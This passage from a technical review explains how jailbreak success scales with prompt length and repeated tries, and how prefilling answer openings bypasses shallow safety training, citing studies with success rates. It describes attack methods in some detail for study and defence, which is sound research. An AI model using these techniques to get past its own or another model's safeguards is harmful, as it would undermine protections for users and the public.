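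Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the pretrained model. They conjecture that reinforcement learning makes harmful behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If β rises fivefold, w must fall to its fifth power to keep ln(1/w)/β the same, for example from one in 100 to one in 10 billion.

### Why training leaves some probability

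The usual reinforcement learning objective gives a reason to expect w to stay above zero. Developers reward good answers but penalise the model, with strength λ, for moving away from its starting distribution. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to one. No finite reward can bring a probability to zero this way.

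If a harmful answer receives R less reward than a harmless one, its odds fall by a factor of e^(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, they fall by a factor of about 22,000. In the two-hypothesis model with r = 1.5, about 25 more examples offset this drop.

If R is the same for every prompt, including prompts full of harmful examples, the odds fall by the same factor everywhere and r does not change. That would match Anil and colleagues' finding that training against many-shot jailbreaking raised the intercept without reducing the exponent. A reward that penalised harmful answers more heavily after longer attacks could lower r as well. But real training only approximates this solution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that common methods, including DPO, fell well short of the best possible reward for a given change in the model.

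### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested which of these quantities training changes. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial sequences generated by five random processes, each representing a behaviour. They then suppressed four of the processes, either by supervised fine-tuning on sequences from the fifth or by DPO, with sequences from the fifth as preferred answers and sequences from the others as rejected ones. Finally, they put examples of a suppressed process in the prompt and measured how probable the correct next symbol became.

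They fitted the resulting curves with a Bayesian law, which for two alternatives is

p(n) = (a × A^(Kn+1) + b × B^(Kn+1)) / (a × A^(Kn) + b × B^(Kn))

In the two-hypothesis model, ε = a/b and r = (A/B)^K. Here a and b are the prior weights of the process shown in the prompt and of the alternative, and A and B are the probabilities that each assigns to the process's symbols. K is learning efficiency, or how much each example counts. Training that lowers only a delays the behaviour. A fall in K would slow learning from examples, and a fall in A would mean the trained model had lost some of its knowledge of the process.

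Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning strongly changed the prior but left the model's knowledge of each process largely intact, so examples could bring the suppressed process back. With more fine-tuning, A fell too. Larger models needed more training before the prior shifted. DPO changed the models' knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it damaged the preferred process, and after enough DPO all the laws the team tried fitted worse. Training can therefore do more than lower the prior, at least in small models and with enough data.

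Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and personality questions. Instruction tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples in the prompt, the fitted weight of that behaviour still approached its maximum. They conclude that the training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

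That conclusion depends on the fitted law, and other laws described the data about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. The Bayesian law extrapolated better on the artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

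### A fixed delay or a multiple

The same reduction in harmful behaviour delays it by very different amounts, depending on which law holds. Dividing the odds by a given factor adds a fixed number of examples under the two-hypothesis model, while raising C under the power law multiplies the number of examples needed.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect the two. They keep the Bayesian odds but let the total evidence grow as n^(1−α), so that later examples count for less:

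ln(odds) = ln ε + g × n^(1−α)

The threshold is then (ln(1/ε)/g)^(1/(1−α)), and doubling ln(1/ε) multiplies it by 2^(1/(1−α)). The table shows how many examples are needed for a 50% chance of harm. It uses r = 1.5 for equal evidence, α = 0.5 for the other two laws, and a value of g that makes the first two columns start at the same number. The starting odds or probability apply at zero examples for the Bayesian laws and at one example for the power law.

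| Starting odds or probability of harm | Equal evidence per example | Diminishing evidence | Power law with K = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 17 | 99 |
| 1 in 1 million | 34 | 68 | 397 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 51 | 153 | 894 |

The last two columns grow at the same rate only because α is 0.5. If α were 0.2, going from one in a thousand to one in a million would multiply the threshold by 2.4 under diminishing evidence and by 32 under the power law. A developer who fits a short stretch of the curve could therefore badly misjudge how much further training would delay the behaviour.

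Bigelow and colleagues tested their law on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of yes/no answers that fit personas such as psychopathy. They also steered the model towards or away from a persona by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. In their theory, steering changes the prior odds but not the evidence in each example. The law's predictions of how many examples it would take for the persona to take over had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. The law failed under very strong steering, which moved the answers towards chance.

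This is good evidence that changing the prior can move the threshold without impairing learning from examples. It is less direct evidence about safety training, which may change more than the prior.

### Where the argument can fail

The theorem requires more than a nonzero probability of harm. If a model ignores its prompt and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, no prompt can make that answer more likely. Such a model has no lasting harmful component for a prompt to strengthen.

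A small change to the two-hypothesis model can put a ceiling on the predicted chance of compliance. If r stays at 1.5 but a complying assistant has a 30% chance of switching permanently to refusal before each answer, the predicted chance that it is still complying at the next answer levels off at 10%, however many harmful examples the prompt contains. With a 10% chance of switching, it levels off at 70%. Training a model to assign such switches a higher probability would lower the ceiling, whereas reducing ε would only delay the approach to it.

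Real models also depart from Bayesian updating. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's forecast should not change on average after it generates some of the missing data itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this on three artificial tasks with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts held steady over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones.

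Results from many-shot attacks also depart from the two-hypothesis model. In that model, the order of examples makes no difference, but refusals seem to protect a language model better when they come after the attacker's text, as in Chen and colleagues' work, than when they come before it. Meaningless text should carry no evidence of compliance, but attacks using it often worked for Kim and colleagues. The near-zero slopes that Ackerman and Panickssery measured after fine-tuning correspond to an r of about 1. These results undermine the exact formula more than the general worry, since attackers still succeeded with longer prompts on many models.

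A finite context window protects a model only if each example provides little evidence. With r = 1.5, ε would have to be below one in 10^510 to keep the threshold above the 2,900 or so examples that fit in a million-token window. With r = 1.01, one in three trillion would be enough. Lowering a behaviour's probability can therefore put it beyond the reach of any prompt that fits in the window, but a reduction that is more than enough against one kind of attack may barely help against another.

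The theorem also does not show how hard the prompt is to find. Wolf and colleagues construct it by sampling from the harmful component. An attacker cannot access that component directly, but the researchers' experiment suggests that a fine-tuned stand-in may be enough. A large value of their formula does not guarantee safety either, because the formula gives an upper limit on the prompt length needed, and a shorter prompt may work.

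Restricting a model's outputs can put a behaviour out of reach. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves that if a system enforces a set of permitted outputs, no prompt can make it match a user's goal that lies outside that set. The developer still has to define the set so that it excludes harmful answers without excluding useful ones.

Wolf and colleagues' theorem also does not apply to filters outside the model, but other impossibility results do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can receive harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. In one version, the model and the attacker share a secret key. The proof that such models can exist is a reason not to expect one filter to protect every model, but it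 does not show that filters must fail on an ordinary model whose developer has not hidden such a key in it.

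## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

A best-of-N attack sends a model many random variations of one harmful request, such as copies with scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one gets a harmful answer. The attacker needs no skill or access to the model's internals, only enough tries, and N is the number of tries allowed. If safety training makes each try less likely to succeed, the attacker can respond by trying more times. As N grows, the attack success rate approaches 100% unless some requests have no chance of success, and testers find it hard to tell a tiny chance from none.

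### Similar exponents and different starting points

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues made up to 10,000 tries at each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when they tried each one once in its original wording. With random variations of each request, the success rate rose to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. On GPT-4o, the rate reached 89% after 10,000 tries. A run of 100 tries per request against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

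After 500 tries on the three models compared, varying the text of a request worked 3.5 to 22 times as well as resending it unchanged. Resending can also work, because a model's answers differ from one try to the next even when the prompt stays the same.

For many models, success followed a power law:

−log(success) = a N^(−b)

The exponent b was similar across many of the models, while a varied considerably. If b is 0.3 and a is 3, the success rate is 5% with one try, 47% with 100 and 83% with 10,000. If a is 6, the rates are 0.25%, 22% and 68%. Doubling a means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same success rate, since 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. Models that differ only in a therefore differ only in how long they delay the attack. The power laws in prompt length gave a similar result, in that training raised the starting point but didn't change the exponent. But Hughes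 and colleagues compared finished models from several developers, so their data don't show how safety training changed any one of them.

A power law fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text attack's success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models where the attack ended up working best.

A few curves, including those for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, flattened at large N because of how answers were graded. The attack stopped once an automated judge flagged an answer as harmful, and people then reviewed the flagged answers. If they decided an answer was not harmful, the request counted as a failure even though the attack had not used its remaining tries.

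### Why an average over requests can follow a power law

If each try at a single request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential pattern for individual requests in the best-of-N data, even for models whose average across requests followed a power law.

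The power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. After N tries, the unbroken requests are mostly those whose chance p of being broken on a single try is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below a small x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share after N tries is roughly proportional to N^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the unbroken share. When success is close to 100%, −log(success) almost equals the unbroken share, so it falls with the same exponent.

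Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. The exponent b therefore measures how many nearly unbreakable requests the test set contains for a given model and attack. Adding very hard requests to the set could lower b without any change to the model.

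Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. The attack's average success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Every request was broken within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average down. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because designers give benchmarks a wide range of difficulty and partly because researchers find simple curves more interesting.

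### An example with two requests

Suppose a test set has only two harmful requests, with success rates per try of 0.1 and 0.001. The table shows the average attack success rate for these requests before and after three possible changes in training.

| Success rates per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.001 (before the change) | 5.1% | 33.1% | 54.8% | 81.6% | above 99.9% |
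| 0.01 and 0.0001 (both divided by ten) | 0.5% | 4.8% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.1 and 0 (harder request set to zero) | 5.0% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 and 0.001 (easier request set to zero) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 31.6% | 50.0% |

Dividing both rates by ten moves the results one column to the right, apart from small differences. On a logarithmic axis, the curve shifts right but keeps its shape. The attacker needs about ten times as many tries to reach any given chance of success, so the change only delays success.

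If training cuts the success rate for one of the two requests to zero, overall success can't exceed 50%, however many tries the attacker makes. Training has then removed the harmful behaviour for that request as far as repeated tries are concerned, although another kind of attack or further training might bring it back. This cap is the same whichever request training protects, but the early results differ. Protecting the easier request cuts success at one try a hundredfold, while protecting the harder one hardly changes success over the first ten tries, so a short test would miss the improvement.

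### Forecasting from a spread of success rates

Because success at large N depends on requests that seldom give way, a forecast must estimate rates too small to have shown up in the test. A simple method takes each request's observed rate at face value, so a request that survives 100 tries gets a rate of zero and counts as safe for ever. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. One parameter sets how many requests have rates near zero, and it becomes the exponent b in

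unbroken share at N tries ≈ unbroken share at n tries × (n/N)^b

One study tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using two automated judges and making 100 tries at each of 159 requests. From these tries, the Beta method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. On GPT-4.1-mini, for example, random text changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests after 1,000 tries. The Beta method had predicted 89.4%, and the simple method 77.2%.

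A small exponent b helps the defender. An attacker needs 5.7 times as many tries to halve the unbroken share when b = 0.4, and 32 times as many when b = 0.2. Feng and colleagues write in one passage that a small exponent helps the attacker, but this contradicts their formula.

The basic Beta law predicts that every request eventually succeeds. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues allow a fraction π of requests to have a success rate of exactly zero, which caps overall success at 1 − π. In the two-request example, π is one half, which gives the 50% ceiling. A tester can't easily estimate π, because requests that never succeed and requests with very low success rates give the same result until the number of tries is large enough for the second kind to succeed.

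### Whether growth turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack can change the form of the curve. They sampled answers from Llama and OLMo models with and without prompt injection, which here meant adding text that a search program had optimised to weaken the model's refusals. Without injection, the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of tries. With strong injection, an exponential factor appeared as well:

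unbroken share ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

In the theorem, μ depends on the safest requests in the population. If some requests have per-try success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a success rate of at least 1 − e^(−μ) per try, the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.01, this minimum rate is about 1%, and the exponential factor multiplies the unbroken share by 0.37 at 100 tries and by 0.00005 at 1,000.

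Halder and colleagues also reproduced both regimes in a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets. Possible answers in this model form clusters, some of them unsafe, and injection moves probability towards the unsafe ones. Among real models, Llama-3.2-3B departed clearly from a power law under injection, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Biroli, a physicist at the University of Chicago, instead attributes the crossover to the limited number of requests in a test set. In the two-request example, the attacker has almost certainly broken the easier request after 100 tries. From then on, the unbroken share is half of 0.999^N, which is a pure exponential. The same happens with 400 requests once only the hardest one matters, after about 1/p tries, where p is that request's success rate per try. Biroli drew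 random subsets of his own requests and found that the exponential part began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

He tested only random variations, so his data do not settle the question for injection attacks. Injection raises success rates, which could produce a true minimum rate across all requests, as Halder and colleagues propose. But it could also succeed on the hardest request in a small test set after fewer tries, which would bring Biroli's effect within the range of the experiment. Repeating the injection attack on test sets of different sizes would help separate the two explanations, because only Biroli's predicts that the crossover moves to larger N as the set grows.

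An unreliable judge can also produce an exponential curve. If it wrongly flags a small share of harmless answers, then with enough tries the model will appear to fail even on a request it always handles safely. Using his main judge on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli found the crossover at about 100 tries. He checked a sample of 97 answers to the 20 hardest requests, all flagged only by this judge, and found that 2 were harmful. With a stricter judge, the crossover was beyond 10,000 tries.

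### A drifting exponent

Biroli also disputes the power law. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best-fit exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000. No single request accounted for most of the unbroken share in this range, so the size of the test set does not explain the rise. With the stricter judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

A rising exponent means a power law fitted to early tries will underestimate later success. That could explain why Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low where the attack worked best. Similarly, nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 main predictions were too low and two were too high, though most of the errors were small.

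To account for the drift, Biroli describes the success of each answer with two barriers:

p = e^(−F − V/T)

F is a fixed barrier for each request. V is an extra obstacle that depends on the random variation, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is. For each request, V follows an exponential distribution with rate β, so its average is 1/β and a lower β means larger obstacles on average. Across requests, F and log β each follow a normal distribution. The five parameters are the means and spreads of F and log β, and the correlation between them.

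The table gives his estimates for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1. The last two rows combine both barriers into one effective barrier, which is the negative logarithm of a request's average success rate per try.

| Quantity | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of F | 0.56 | 2.14 |
| Spread of F | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| Mean of log β | 2.03 | −2.09 |
| Spread of log β | 0.84 | 1.11 |
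| Correlation of F and log β | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Mean effective barrier | 0.72 | 4.40 |
| Spread of effective barrier | 0.32 | 1.76 |

More than half of the rise in the effective barrier comes from obstacles that differ between variations. In the tuned model, most variations of a typical request have almost no chance of succeeding, but a few have a fairly good chance. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that successful variations worked again about 20% of the time when sent again. An attacker who tries new variations is searching for one with a low obstacle.

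Biroli tested this part of the theory directly on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. He used the model's internal activations to estimate how high an obstacle each random variation faced, then adjusted the variation to lower or raise that obstacle by about one standard deviation. The share of answers flagged by the main judge rose from 5.6% to 16.4% when he lowered the obstacle and fell to 2.2% when he raised it. Adjustments in a random direction had no clear effect.

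### Extrapolating from 100 to 10,000 tries

To test the five-parameter law, Biroli attacked the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned Qwen models with 400 requests from AdvBench, another public collection. He drew 100 variations of each request and sampled 300 answers to each variation. He then fitted the law to these results and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 variations, with one answer to each.

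Beyond 100 tries, the new law's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both models. The Beta law of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.6 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B model. The new law was also more accurate with the stricter judge and when Biroli counted only answers that both judges flagged. It was usually more accurate on requests left out of the fit, too.

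The laws differ in how many very hard requests they assume. Under Biroli's law, success rates are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a normal distribution). A log-normal distribution has fewer rates extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls faster than any fixed power of N.

This is good evidence for the shape of the curve on these two models, but it does not provide a way to forecast an attack from a small sample. Biroli's fit used 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the 10,000-try attack it predicted. It extrapolated to more variations but fewer total answers. Feng and colleagues extrapolated less far, to 1,000 tries, but used only 100 answers per request.

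### Why a wide spread helps only against persistent attackers

The base model's effective barrier of 0.72 corresponds to a success rate of 49% per try, and the tuned model's barrier of 4.40 corresponds to 1.2%. Instruction tuning therefore reduced a typical request's chance of success on each try by a factor of about 40. It also made success rates vary much more between requests. In the base model, a request one standard deviation easier than average was about twice as likely to succeed as one a standard deviation harder, compared with 34 times as likely in the tuned model.

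The two-request example shows why this spread matters. Success rates of 0.1 and 0.001 per try have the same average barrier as two rates of 0.01. At one try, the unequal pair averages 5% success and the equal pair 1%, because the easy request already succeeds 10% of the time. At 1,000 tries, the unequal pair averages 82% and the equal pair almost 100%, because the hard request still has a 37% chance of never having succeeded.

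The next table makes the same comparison for Qwen2.5-7B, using Biroli's means and spreads and assuming the barriers are normally distributed. The last row shows a hypothetical model with the tuned model's mean barrier and the base model's spread.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (mean 0.72, spread 0.32) | 51% | 99% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
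| Instruction-tuned (mean 4.40, spread 1.76) | 5% | 24% | 63% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Hypothetical (mean 4.40, spread 0.32) | 1.3% | 12% | 70% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The wider spread makes the tuned model about four times as vulnerable to a single try as the hypothetical one. After 1,000 tries, however, 7% of requests to the tuned model have still not succeeded, compared with fewer than 0.1% for the hypothetical model. A developer worried about casual misuse would want to start by strengthening refusals of the requests that are easiest to break, though this would do little against an attacker who makes thousands of tries.

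Tuning thus raised the threshold and flattened the curve. By the same calculation, an attacker needs about 50 tries to break half the requests on the tuned model, compared with one on the base model. Breaking 95% takes about 1,400 tries on the tuned model and five or six on the base model.

None of these curves has a ceiling below 100%, because the law assumes there is none. A normal distribution of barriers gives every request some chance of success, so fitting it cannot show that training removed a behaviour. When Biroli counted only answers that both judges flagged, 43 of the 400 requests to the tuned 7B model failed on all 10,000 tries. His method treats these requests as censored observations, with barriers that are high but finite. A success rate of exactly zero would also fit their results.

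### What the Qwen barriers measure

In most of these experiments, Biroli added random noise to the numerical form in which the model receives the user's words, rather than changing the text of the request. This requires access to the model itself. When he randomly changed letters in the text as a check, the curves for the 3B model had the same form but different parameters.

He also tuned the noise for each family of models so that the typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of tries. That range corresponds to effective barriers of about 3.0 to 4.6, so average barriers are of little use for judging which of two models from different families is safer. On the 3B model, halving the noise raised the mean barrier from 3.0 to 6.8. Comparing the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B avoids part of this problem because both received the same amount of noise, although a different amount might have produced a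 different gap.

Instruction tuning also teaches a model more than safety training does, including how to follow requests and hold a conversation, and Biroli had no version of Qwen with only one kind of training. Better instruction-following could lower the barrier by making harmful answers more useful, or raise it if the model asked for clarification about garbled input. The gap between 0.72 and 4.40 could therefore overstate or understate the effect of safety training. All five models in the study had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the base model's figures come from 100 requests.

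The main judge, a small model called Granite Guardian, flagged far too many answers. In a blind human audit of 500 answers from the 3B model, only 14% of the answers Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, after weighting for how often each kind of answer occurred, compared with 79% for the stricter HarmBench judge. Requiring both judges to agree raised the tuned 7B model's mean barrier from 4.40 to 6.74 and its spread from 1.76 to 2.25, which lowers the typical success rate per try from 1.2% to about 0.12%. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels only for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. The base model's barrier would probably rise too, so the size of the gap between the base and tuned models under a more reliable judge remains unknown.

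## Refusals that depend on the first words of the answer

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026), a study by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

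The same short piece of text worked in every domain tested, including cyberattacks, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

A fixed opening can't contain the answers to many different requests, so the model must already have been able to write them. Safety training had only delayed the harmful behaviour, and the delay was very short against this attack. Once an attacker has a working opening, most requests take a single attempt. Without one, an attacker would need about 1,700 tries per request to reach a 99.4% success rate, even if every request were equally easy to break and each try had an independent 0.3% chance of success.

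### How far into an answer safety training reaches

A language model generates each token based on the request and the answer so far, and it treats words that someone else has written into the answer much like its own. If safety training mainly teaches a model how to begin its answer, someone who writes the beginning for it can bypass most of that training.

Qi, Panda and colleagues found evidence for this in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), they compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, they gave both versions of a model the request and the answer up to that point, then compared their predictions for the next token.

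Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The safety-trained model assigns v probability p(v), and the base model assigns it q(v). The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

Suppose the next token can only begin a refusal or continue a harmful answer. If training raises the probability of refusal from 5% in the base model to 99%, the divergence is about 2.9. If training raises it only to 6%, the divergence is about 0.001.

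In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The researchers also showed that starting with a refusal phrase reduces harmful answers even in models without safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the base model start its answers with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help. Training that only makes a refusal phrase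 more likely can therefore make a model look much safer.

It also explains why a model can fail so suddenly. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Suppose training cuts the probability that the model generates the first token of a harmful answer to one in a million, but leaves the probability that it completes the answer from there at 90%. A user who asks directly will almost never see this answer. An attacker who supplies the first token will get the rest of it 90% of the time. Making the first token a thousand times rarer would not affect this attacker, because the model doesn't have to generate that token.

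### Why later tokens change less

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have no natural reason to write the start of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so training has few chances to correct what follows.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose that the training process causes this dependence on the first words. Early tokens influence the prediction of every later token, so the weights that govern them receive corrections from many parts of the answer. Later tokens receive weaker corrections because they contribute mainly to their own predictions and depend on longer chains of context. The paper gives a formula for the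 strength of the correction at each position, but its main text reports no measurements of that strength.

They do report that the divergence between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later, so the pattern extends beyond Llama 2 and Gemma. Their other indicator, the number of "base-favoured" tokens, is harder to interpret. The base model assigns these tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. Harmful contexts had about 45 of these tokens at early positions, compared with 30 in harmless contexts. At later positions, the counts were about 35 and 25.

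Token probabilities must add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely. However thorough the training, the base model will give some tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. Most of the common ones were formatting and punctuation. The count also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

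The explanation based on missing data has more support, because adding the missing examples greatly reduced the problem.

### Training a model to return to refusal

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples that combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, half of the refusals came at the start of the answer and the rest came after 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text, so the model had to learn to break off and refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary requests, using the original model's answers to the ordinary requests as targets.

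They then supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often the model continued it harmfully.

| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The original model's attack success rate rose steeply as the supplied opening got longer, then levelled off at about 57%. Without a supplied opening, the base model answered 68.6% of the same requests harmfully, which is not much higher. Five tokens were enough to undo most of what safety training had achieved on these requests. After recovery training, attack success was lower by a factor of more than 12 at every length tested.

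The training also helped against two other attacks that work partly by avoiding an opening refusal. One adds a suffix to the request, found by computer search, that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Its success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The other varies the settings that control how the model samples its words, so that sometimes, by chance, the answer doesn't start with a refusal. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the first set and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another.

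The model lost little general ability. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows ordinary instructions, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, its scores changed by at most 1.3 points.

These results show that shallowness comes from particular kinds of training and is not inherent to safety training. Training on a few hundred examples of a kind that developers had left out changed the model's behaviour far into its answers. But the gain against the suffix attack was much smaller, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the improved model's safeguards. Recovery training made the harmful behaviour harder to elicit but did not remove it.

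The reported tests also don't show whether the model would recover from a harmful opening longer than any in its training. Training used up to 100 tokens of harmful text, but the tests supplied no more than 40. Ackerman and Panickssery's work on many-shot jailbreaking has the same gap.

### What happens to the ability inside the model

Evidence from inside models also suggests that ordinary safety training leaves harmful abilities largely in place. Jain and colleagues, whose 2024 study found that safety training made small weight changes that acted mainly on unsafe inputs, tested what happened when they made those changes larger or smaller. If W is a set of weights before safety training and ΔW is the change that training made, the adjusted weights are

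W + α × ΔW

At α = 0, the model is as it was before safety training, and at α = 1 it is the finished model. Raising α above 1 strengthened refusals further. In a model that had received only supervised safety training, this increased resistance to jailbreaks without reducing performance on safe inputs. Scaling up the same small change can therefore increase protection, which suggests that the finished models had not reached the limit of what this kind of training could do.

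Preference optimisation and unlearning also separated the internal activations of safe and unsafe inputs more sharply than supervised fine-tuning did, and made jailbreaks harder to produce. Even so, jailbreaks against one version trained with preference optimisation succeeded 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the kind of jailbreak. Most of these results come from the small artificial-language models, although the separation of activations also appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

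According to Jain and colleagues, other work from the same period had a similar result, showing that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while altering its parameters only minimally. The work they cite includes Lee and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a case study of toxicity.

A small change in the weights could still damage an ability, so it doesn't prove that the ability survives. More direct evidence comes from what a jailbroken model can do. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused every harmful request made directly. Three different attacks, one of which supplied the opening words of the answer, then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. While jailbroken, the model kept nearly all of its normal performance on biology, chemistry and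 coding tasks, so it still had the general skills that a harmful answer would draw on.

Bach and colleagues tried to strengthen safety training at later positions by amplifying the difference between the base and trained models. They first did this during text generation, lowering each token's score in proportion to how strongly the base model favoured it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of attacks that supplied the first four tokens of the answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Results on most tests of general ability changed by less than two points. However, the method requires running the base model alongside the trained one, and anyone running a downloaded copy could omit this step.

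They then trained a similar correction into the weights. A copy of the model learned to imitate a "teacher" whose predictions exaggerated the effects of the original safety training, while a penalty lowered the probability of the 100 tokens that the base model most favoured in harmful contexts. The table shows how often longer supplied openings succeeded before and after this training.

| Model | Before | After |
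|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 96% to 98% across model families, but these figures work out at 48% to 98%. The best result was on the oldest model, which was already the most resistant. On that model, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.8% against 0.5% for Bach and colleagues' method. This gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method, though Bach and colleagues did not report results for the simpler one on the three newer models.

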